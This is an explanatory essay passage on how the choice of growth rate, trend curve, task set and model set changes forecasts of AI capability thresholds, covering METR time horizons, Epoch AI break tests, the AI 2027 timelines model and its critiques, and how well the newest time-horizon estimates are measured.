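The crossing formula uses a single growth rate, but most AI trends have several, depending on the period measured. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set of time horizons. In the same series, the doubling time of the 50% horizon was 196.5 days measured from 2019, 130.8 days from 2023 and 88.6 days from 2024.

The choice matters most for distant thresholds. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, so reaching it from 40 hours takes a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. The table shows how long that takes at each rate, and the crossing date if the horizon was 40 hours at the end of November 2026. The last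 row uses the newest doubling time for METR's series, 3.6 months, which was reported in November.

| Growth rate used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to 2,000 hours | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6x | 1,110 days | December 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9x | 740 days | December 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17x | 500 days | April 2028 |
| Newest figure | about 110 days | 10x | 620 days | August 2028 |

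The newest doubling time is longer than the January figure for the period since 2024, but this doesn't show that progress slowed. METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

Forecasters faced this choice at the start of 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The three rates in METR's January table would have given 18, 35 and 87 hours for the same date. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours.

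### Long windows and short windows

A long window averages over periods that may have little in common. METR's series begins with GPT-2, which could do tasks that take a person a few seconds. If developers have since found faster ways to improve their models, the early data don't reflect the current rate of improvement.

A short window avoids this problem but contains few models, so noise affects the estimated growth rate more. METR's original report noted that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, says that only six data points supported that estimate. The January table has more data but gives no interval for the doubling time since 2024. Its interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days.

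The starting date can matter as much as the number of points. On the new tasks, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in its March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes in its November 2023 version. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. A line from the earlier GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days, while a line from the later one gives 116 days. The second line is steeper because it leaves out eight months in which the horizon barely changed. A window that opens in January 2024 also leaves out most of that plateau.

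The last model in a short window can also distort the growth rate. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from five hours to 12, which implies doubling every two months. But as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range is consistent with anything from no progress between the two models to a doubling every three weeks. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

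A short window can also capture a real but temporary burst of growth, as happened with OpenAI's 2018 figure for training compute. The forum post on METR's trend predicts that the recent speed-up will be temporary too. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which initially used little of developers' compute. Developers could multiply that amount quickly, but once it makes up a sizeable fraction of their total compute, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

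### Testing for a break in 2024

Ideally, the window would start when the present rate of growth began. A forecaster can look for that date by fitting the data with one straight line, then with two lines that meet at a break. Two lines always fit at least as well because they are more flexible, so they are evidence of a change in the growth rate only if they improve the fit by more than the extra flexibility would explain.

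Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested whether the growth rate of the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had changed. It used data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. The researchers tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, and April 8, 2024 left the smallest errors. The best score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. A target 28 points away would take 3.4 years to reach at the earlier rate and 1.8 years at the later one.

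AIC and BIC are standard scores for comparing fits. Both reward accuracy and penalise extra parameters, and lower values are better. The single line scored 48.8 on AIC and the two lines 43.6. On BIC, which has the harsher penalty, the scores were 50.4 and 47.0. Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means the data are about six times as likely under a break as under a steady trend. Someone who initially thought a break five times less likely than a steady trend would end up roughly undecided.

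The evidence is probably somewhat weaker than that, because searching over 5,000 dates gives many chances to find one that fits the noise, and the usual penalties don't fully account for this. But when Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, the two lines still scored better on AIC 90% of the time and on BIC about 80% of the time.

The test is better at detecting a speed-up than at measuring or dating it. The 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and growth after it could be 1.3 to 3.1 times as fast as before. The method also assumes a single sudden change. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which introduced the approach behind the index, notes that real accelerations may be more gradual.

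For METR's series, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the break in February or March 2024. Reasoning models could have caused the speed-up only if the October date is right, because OpenAI released o1-preview, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The post notes that several models without this ability are already on the faster trend.

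A 40% speed-up is also much smaller than the one in METR's fits to different time periods. On the older tasks, which Epoch AI used, growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as growth since 2019. Part of the gap probably arises because the 40% estimate requires the two trend lines to meet. A separate fit to the years since 2024 can start below the end of the old trend, which makes it steeper, and it will do so after a plateau.

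Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test, fitting each candidate trend to the early part of the data and scoring how well it predicted the following six months. The test covered the ECI, METR's series, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML (a set of programming tasks). On the first three, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models and for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

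A one-off jump is a problem for short windows because fitting a single line includes the jump in the growth rate. At 88.6 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 8.2 times in two years. If a jump supplied two of those doublings, the lasting doubling time would be 117 days, and the wait for a 2,000-hour horizon would be 660 days instead of 500.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a break reliably. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

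*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, another forum post, argues that the speed-up in both the ECI and METR's series could be the same measurement artefact, since researchers build benchmarks with current models in mind. The agreement between the two series is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. A speed-up in measured performance around 2024 is still more likely than not, and a forecast that uses only the rate since 2019 is probably too slow. But the evidence doesn't single out 88.6 days as the new doubling time.

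### How the set of tasks changes the trend

METR's doubling times also changed because it changed its tests. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software, but its comparisons suggest this had little effect.

The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. The doubling time from the March 2023 GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore fell from 187 days on the old tasks to 148 days on the new ones.

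| Window | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

When the trend is fitted to data since 2023, switching to the new tasks moves the projected date of a 2,000-hour horizon more than six months earlier. The models are the same, and 155 tasks appear in both versions of the task set, though METR revised some of them.

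The growth rate fitted to data since 2019 barely changed, but this doesn't independently support it, because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. With those early points fixed, the lower scores for GPT-4 and the higher scores for recent models largely cancelled out in the fit.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them, but it considers the new set better overall. The new doubling times lie within the old confidence intervals. However, those intervals show how much the doubling times could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and replacing only part of the set should have changed the result less than a full replacement would.

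The 31 long tasks are the weakest part of the new set, because METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated how long the others would take. In METR's notes on the limits of the method, one of its researchers relays a colleague's warning that a consistent error in these estimates would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the estimates were double the true times and this doubled recent horizons, the corrected doubling time since 2024 would be about 101 days instead of 88.6. The growth rate since 2019 would change much less, because horizons grew from seconds to hours over that period and a factor of two is a small part of that growth.

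### How the set of models changes the trend

METR and Epoch AI normally fit their trends to record-setters, the models that beat everything released before them. This suits forecasts of when the first model will reach a threshold, because a fit to all models would include small, cheap ones that were never meant to set records. But there are few record-setters. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1, of which 11 were record-setters.

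Choosing record-setters also favours models whose measurements happened to be too high. If the measurement errors stayed the same size, this would raise the whole line without making it steeper. But the errors have been growing as models' abilities exceed what the available tasks can measure, so the latest records are the most likely to be inflated.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. If an analyst records the best available score each day, the line stays flat between releases and lags behind what developers can already do. When releases come closer together, the lag shrinks, so the line rises faster than capability does. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing sloping lines between records, and also by using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its conclusions about acceleration held in both checks.

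Most series include only public models, and not all of those. METR says its tracker is not a complete record of the most capable models. After the May 8, 2026 update, the tracker still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A missing model can change the trend if it belongs at the end of a series, but it has little effect in the middle.

Unreleased models made a difference in a recent study of Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asked whether the company's use of AI in its own research had sped up its progress. On Anthropic's internal capability index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models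 that Anthropic had not yet released, three of them according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

Those models also affect which kind of change the data support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in the trend. He argues that the internal models rule this out. ("RSI" in both titles stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.)

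An analyst who adds internal models has to date them the same way as the public ones. Suppose a developer normally releases a model three months after finishing it. If the analyst dates the public models by release and the newest internal model by completion, a year's progress appears to take nine months, and growth looks a third faster.

METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, so a return to normal would look like acceleration when compared with that period. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its competitors. One company can do that for a while without the overall record rising any faster, so Anthropic's rate is a poor choice for projecting the whole field. Outsiders can't determine how much this matters because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

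### How the choice of quantity changes the rate

Different measures of capability may grow at different rates. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the ECI's growth since April 2024 implies a doubling every 118 days, and its earlier growth implies one every 219 days. A forecaster who projects from the ECI therefore gets a later date than one who uses METR's doubling time of 88.6 days.

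Naam prefers tasks that AI companies give their own models at work. Google's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long, and OpenAI's do so on tasks about 16 minutes long, after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. The large difference in task lengths is strong evidence that benchmark horizons don't transfer directly to real work. The slow growth is weaker evidence, since four months is an even shorter window than the ones that suggest acceleration.

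Forecasts of physical limits have the same problem with hardware, because each limit calls for a different growth rate. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the computing performance of the leading AI clusters (groups of chips that work as one machine) grew 2.5x a year and their power demand grew 2.0x a year.

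| Quantity | Growth per year | Matching ceiling | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5x | Largest possible training run, in FLOP | 1.4 |
| Performance of a leading cluster | 2.5x | Chips available to one cluster, in H100-equivalents | 2.5 |
| Power of a leading cluster | 2.0x | Power available at one site, in gigawatts | 3.3 |

Power grows more slowly than performance because chips become more efficient. Dividing the yearly growth in performance (2.5x) by that in power (2.0x) gives an efficiency gain of 1.25x a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run figure of 1.28x for operations per watt. Training compute grows faster than performance partly because developers run their clusters for longer, which accounts for about 1.4x of the factor of two between the two growth rates. Lower-precision arithmetic, or training on more than one cluster, could account for the rest. This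 accounting is rough because the figures come from different samples.

Using one quantity's growth rate to project another can shift a date by years in either direction. Suppose a cluster draws 0.8 gigawatts and its site can supply at most 8. At the growth rate for power, the cluster reaches that limit in 3.3 years. Applying AI compute's growth rate of 5x a year to power instead gives 1.4 years.

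The opposite mistake makes a limit look too distant. Epoch AI estimates that the power supply could support a training run of 2e29 FLOP. Growing to that size from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP takes 3.7 years at 5x a year, but 8.6 years at the growth rate for power. The longer figure counts efficiency twice. Epoch AI's estimate already assumes better chips, lower precision and longer runs, and the growth rate for power is low because it leaves those gains out.

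The growth rate and the power limit must also have the same scope. The 2.0x figure describes single clusters, so the matching limit is the 1 to 5 gigawatts that Epoch AI thought one campus might have by 2030. A training run spread over several sites can increase its power use faster than any single site can, and its limit is the sites' combined power supply.

Even a correctly matched rate may include a source of growth that will soon end. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months. If that happens and nothing else changes, training compute will grow 3.6x a year instead of 5x.

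## Which curve should be drawn through the data?

The previous section compared growth rates, assuming each would stay constant. A forecaster also has to decide whether growth will speed up or level off, and that decision can move the date of a distant threshold by years. Most AI forecasts use one of three curves.

For an exponential with doubling time *T*, a level of *y*₀ today becomes, after a time *t*,

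*y* = *y*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Many curves are superexponential, but the one that has caused the most argument makes each doubling shorter than the last by a fixed fraction *a*:

*y* = *y*₀ × 2^*n*, where *n* = log(1 − *at*/*T*) / log(1 − *a*)

Here *n* is the number of doublings completed and *T* is the length of the first one.

A logistic curve that flattens at a ceiling *L* is

*y* = *L* / (1 + (*L*/*y*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*T*))

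In this case *T* is the doubling time far below the ceiling.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Suppose an exponential *z* matches a logistic curve *y* while both are far below the ceiling. Then *y* = *zL*/(*z* + *L*), and rearranging gives

(*z* − *y*) / *z* = *y* / *L*

The left side is the fraction by which the logistic falls below the exponential, and the right side is the share of the ceiling already reached. A trend at 10% of its ceiling is therefore only 10% below a pure exponential. The table applies this to a quantity that initially doubles every four months.

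| Share of ceiling reached | Lag behind the exponential | Time to the ceiling if growth were exponential from here | Time to 90% of the ceiling on the logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 27 months | 39 months |
| 10% | 18 days | 13 months | 25 months |
| 25% | 7 weeks | 8 months | 19 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 4 months | 13 months |

At 10% of the ceiling, the trend is about a year from its halfway point and only 18 days behind schedule.

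METR (2026) puts the error bars on its time horizons at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. A 10% shortfall is too small to detect with errors of that size. A single measurement would stand out only if the shortfall were about half, and by then the trend is halfway to its ceiling. Averaging across models helps, but if their errors were independent, it would still take more than 40 models, all at about 10% of the ceiling, to distinguish the shortfall from chance. METR's January 2026 revision re-estimated only 14 models. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than single measurements because the models share some of the error, but not enough to change the conclusion.

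Fitting a logistic curve doesn't solve the problem. On RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning research skills, a reference solution scores 1.0. AI 2027, a scenario discussed below, estimated when AI would match the best humans, whose score it put at 1.5. It fitted a logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0. A physicist who blogs as titotal instead estimated the ceiling from the data and got about 0.5, barely above the scores models already had.

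Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied that a ceiling of 0.5 makes no sense when reference solutions reach 1.0. He is right, but his argument relies on knowledge of the test, not on the trend in scores. The forecasters had also tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and found that the date hardly changed. All of those ceilings are above 1.5, the score whose arrival they were forecasting, and a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach it.

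### How an accelerating curve reaches infinity

The opposite danger is a curve that accelerates too much. If the first doubling takes *T* and each later one is shorter by a fraction *a*, the time for all of them together is

*T* + *T*(1 − *a*) + *T*(1 − *a*)² + … = *T* / *a*

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months. There are infinitely many doublings, but their lengths add up to a finite total.

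The next table gives the number of months to several targets. A 40-hour time horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after 5.6 doublings.

| Each doubling is shorter by | 5.6 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 23 | 40 | 80 | never |
| 5% | 20 | 32 | 51 | 80 |
| 10% | 18 | 26 | 35 | 40 |
| 15% | 16 | 21 | 26 | 27 |

The choice of curve changes the date by at most seven months for the nearest target, but by four and a half years for a millionfold rise (20 doublings). With strong acceleration, the target has little effect on the date. At 15%, a millionfold rise comes only four months after a thousandfold rise.

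Acceleration is as hard to detect in past data as a ceiling is. Suppose each doubling on the true curve takes 10% less time than the one before, and a forecaster has watched the curve rise 32-fold, or five doublings. On a logarithmic chart, a straight line from the first point to the last stays within about 25% of the curve. Yet the next five doublings would take ten months on the true curve and 16 months on the line.

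### Four curves through METR's data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted on LessWrong in February 2026, tests how well METR's results determine the shape of the trend. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a trend, but the reanalysis estimates everything at once with an item-response model, a tool examiners have used since the 1960s.

In an exam, each student has an ability, and each question has a difficulty and a discrimination (how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones). Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions:

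probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

A task's difficulty for an AI rises with the logarithm of the time a person needs, but tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty by a random amount. This variation turned out to be large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

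A model's ability depends on its release date, again with a random amount added. Because difficulty follows the logarithm of task length, a straight line for ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The reanalysis fits that line and three other curves. The table gives the average date on which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals.

| Curve for ability | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
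|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | can bend either way, but bends upwards here | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | flattens | almost never | almost never |

All four curves fit the existing data about equally well, with Brier scores of about 0.067. (A Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.25.) On a second measure, which scores how well a curve predicts each result from the others, they differed by at most about six points. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, but the data did not move the estimate of that date from the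 analyst's prior assumption.

The linear version has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's own recent estimates. The dates look late for that rate, probably because a month here means 720 hours around the clock, while METR counts a month as 167 working hours. Going from the five-hour horizons of December 2025 to 720 hours takes 7.2 doublings, which gives July 2028, near the linear date in the table. A threshold of 167 hours would be reached about nine months earlier.

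After another year of progress, it is still unclear which curve is right. Starting from five hours and using the dates in the table, the linear curve implies a horizon of roughly 30 hours in November 2026, and the quadratic curve implies roughly 45. Todd's estimate for the best available models, from the previous section, was 30 to 40 hours.

A METR researcher replied that the organisation has data going back to 2019, but the reanalysis had used only the newer results. He expected most of the curves to fit the earlier years badly and thought that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. When the analyst refitted all four curves to the combined data, the fits were again nearly equal, with Brier scores of about 0.064 and a spread of at most three points on the other measure. The older models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve follows well. The analyst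 did not try two straight lines that meet at a break, the shape that Epoch AI's tests favoured for its capabilities index, so there may be a better curve than these four.

The reanalysis also distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on average across all tasks of that length. Very hard tasks pull this average down, so the marginal horizon was shorter by a factor of ten or more. For a one-month threshold, using the marginal horizon delays the linear date from February 2029 to October 2030, but the quadratic date only from February 2028 to January 2029. A lower horizon estimate delays the date less on an accelerating curve because the additional doublings come later, when each takes less time.

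The analyst first claimed that METR's method yields the typical horizon, but withdrew this after METR objected. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and his 80% horizons were twice as long as METR's rather than much shorter. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis treated errors in METR's estimated task times as real differences in difficulty. The analyst had already warned that treating those times as exact makes all the intervals too narrow.

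### The AI 2027 timelines model

The longest public argument about curve choice concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

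The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons:

1. Start at 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of about 4.5 months.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic six weeks.
3. Choose a curve. Lifland gave 45% probability to a superexponential whose doublings shrink by 10%, 45% to an exponential, and 10% to growth that slows.
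4. Add some months for making the system fast and cheap.
5. Shorten the result to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

A program repeats this many times with randomly drawn values and reports the spread of dates. The forecasters preferred the other method, which starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, extends the time horizon to a lower threshold, and adds guesses for several remaining gaps between benchmark tasks and real work.

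titotal published a long critique in June 2025. He objected above all to the superexponential curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, it reaches infinity after 45 months, around the start of 2029, whatever threshold the forecaster has chosen. Ignoring steps 4 and 5, the curve takes 29 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 37 to reach Lifland's, although the second is 80 times higher. An exponential would take 45 and 73.

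The starting level matters just as little. When a critic replaced the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date hardly moved. This 60-billion-fold cut adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each, but the median moved only eight years, from 2027 to 2035.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, by Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. They would shift the whole curve to the right so that it still has the original doubling time when it reaches 15 minutes. In their example, which has a five-month doubling time and a starting horizon of one millisecond, the shift makes the first doubling take about 40 months, and the horizon reaches infinity in 33 years instead of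 four.

This answer is sound for anyone who accepts the curve. It also means that the published program gave wrong results whenever someone changed the starting horizon but not the doubling time. Lifland had agreed earlier that the program's behaviour at very low horizons was unreasonable. For a realistic measurement error of a factor of two, the correction moves the date when the curve reaches infinity by only about half a year.

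titotal also complained that the model had little empirical support. He fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly see a difference in fit. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves that a forecaster could defend by discounting some of the data, without endorsing any of them.

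| Curve | 80% horizon of six weeks | 80% horizon of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with Jurkovic's middle values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of ten hours | never | never |

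The two fastest curves have already failed, because six weeks of work is about 250 hours and the 50% horizon estimated for late 2026 is only 30 to 40 hours. The 80% horizon must be even shorter. The other four curves remain possible. Lifland and Kokotajlo said they agreed with this part of the critique and would have been happy to publish it themselves.

### How uncertainty about the doubling time made the dates earlier

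Another critic on LessWrong objected to how the model handled uncertainty. The forecasters drew doubling times from log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. One such distribution in the RE-Bench method had an 80% range from half a month to 18 months. Its mean was eight months and its median was three months, but its most likely value was 13 days.

The critic's stronger objection is that the distribution of doubling times is too wide. With so wide a range, very early dates come more from uncertainty about the growth rate than from evidence that growth is fast. The critic had first blamed the log-normal shape and proposed an inverse Gaussian, another skewed distribution. But an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance has nearly the same 80% range, from 0.44 to 18.7 months, so switching to it would leave about as many very short doubling times.

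One of titotal's readers pointed out that when a forecast mixes curves, more uncertainty about doubling times can make the median date earlier. Suppose 45% of the simulations are superexponential and nearly all of those finish early. The overall median then falls when another 5% have finished, which is about the fastest 9% of the exponential simulations. Widening the range of doubling times makes that 9% finish sooner, so the median moves earlier. To avoid being misled, a forecaster can report the dates for each curve separately.

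### What the forecasters conceded

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Correcting everything they pointed out, along with a few small improvements of the group's own, moved Lifland's median for the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

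Nine months of that shift came from one programming error. In the model, AI makes research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrive. According to the LessWrong version of *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the program interpolated between those two multipliers, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to interpolate between the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives 1.87. titotal found the error by running the model backwards, which implied that AI had been slowing research down a few years earlier.

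The forecasters accepted several other points:

- They had presented one case as exponential, although the assumed research speed-up made it accelerate too.
- A graph they had shared widely did not come from the model and did not represent its typical output.
- The write-up did not make clear that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement after fitting the curve.
- One of their arguments for acceleration pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal replied that if older models waited longer for release, a chart of release dates makes recent progress look faster than it was.

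By December 2025, the forecasters thought the superexponential curve deserved more weight than the original 45%, even though the forecasts they were then preparing had later dates overall.

They also defended relying on judgement where data are missing. titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical or empirical support before people base decisions on it, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answers that nobody can avoid taking a position. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is assuming something about how soon AI will change the profession, even without putting a number on it. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean equal odds for each of the next thousand years or a fair chance within five years, and those call for different plans. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of titotal's technical critique but still defends the use of such models.

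Lifland is right that some judgement is unavoidable, because the data don't determine the curve, but the date then depends heavily on that judgement. One LessWrong commenter distinguished a forecast that extends a measured trend from one in which thoughtful people choose values that match their intuitions. These are different kinds of evidence. Lifland mostly agreed, and said that the number of freely chosen values was a reason to distrust the forecast.

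### What theory could justify each shape?

If the fit can't decide, a forecaster needs a reason to expect one shape over another.

A simple argument for exponential growth treats a long task as a chain of steps, each with the same small chance *h* of a mistake that makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *h*)^*n*, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69/*h* steps and doubles whenever developers halve *h*. Growth is exponential if they do so at regular intervals, but the model doesn't explain why they would. Toby Ord, a philosopher, found that the model fits METR's original data reasonably well. However, it predicts a 50% horizon about three times the 80% horizon, and METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were about 320 and 42 minutes, a ratio of almost eight.

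If an AI notices and corrects its own mistakes, a failed step delays the task instead of ending it. One of the AI Futures Project's two arguments for acceleration is similar. Doubling task length from one minute to two mostly takes more specialised knowledge, which an AI has to acquire field by field. Doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and recovering from errors. Those skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should be easier.

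titotal doubts this for language models. They learn from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. A reader of the *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* added that its account of planning is so general that it would also cover a colony of bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic. Longer tasks might need abilities that today's models lack altogether, in which case progress could stall at some length before it sped up.

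The other argument for faster-than-exponential growth comes from the definition of a time horizon. METR's original paper pointed out that if an AI can do every task human experts can, with at least 80% success, then its 80% horizon is infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. Lifland supports this with a thought experiment about a programmer working 100 times faster than normal, who can make 100 attempts at a task in the time usually needed for one. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the programmer succeeds 87% of the time, provided they can tell which attempt worked.

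This is a good argument that the curve eventually bends upwards, but it doesn't establish when. Growth could stay exponential until just before the end. titotal also asked what would drive the final increase. With the model's middle values, the horizon would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, too short a time for computing power, data or staff to change much.

Lifland estimated the bend from his own experience of programming. He expected acceleration to become substantial at tasks of weeks to months. When he compared the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, he estimated that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave 30%. If the first doubling takes four months, the projected task length becomes infinite after 57 months at 7% and after 13 months at 30%. He kept a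 single rate for the new model, with a median of 8%, because 30% fitted past data badly and he found no better curve that was equally simple. He didn't consider this strong evidence, but there was little other evidence available.

Fitting a logistic curve requires evidence for a ceiling that doesn't come from the trend itself. Many benchmarks have a known ceiling, because no model can answer more than 100% of the questions correctly, and errors in the answer key can lower that limit. Time horizons have no known maximum, and titotal called his own ten-hour ceiling arbitrary. Estimates of power and chip supply provide a ceiling for training compute, but those supplies keep growing, so training compute is more likely to shift to slower exponential growth than to stop growing.

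## How well is the latest point measured?

A projection starts from the newest models whatever growth rate and curve the forecaster chooses, and these are the models whose time horizons METR can measure least precisely. The best documented case is Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, then published a note in March showing how much that estimate changes under other reasonable methods.

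### How METR fits a time horizon

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, separately for each model. In the March note, METR writes the curve as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × (ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task. The level, *h*, is the 50% horizon, because a task of exactly that length makes the exponent zero and the chance of success one half. The slope, *β*, sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives

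80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

so the steeper the curve, the closer together the two horizons are. For Opus 4.6 the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6 and the following predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 124 hours | 20% |

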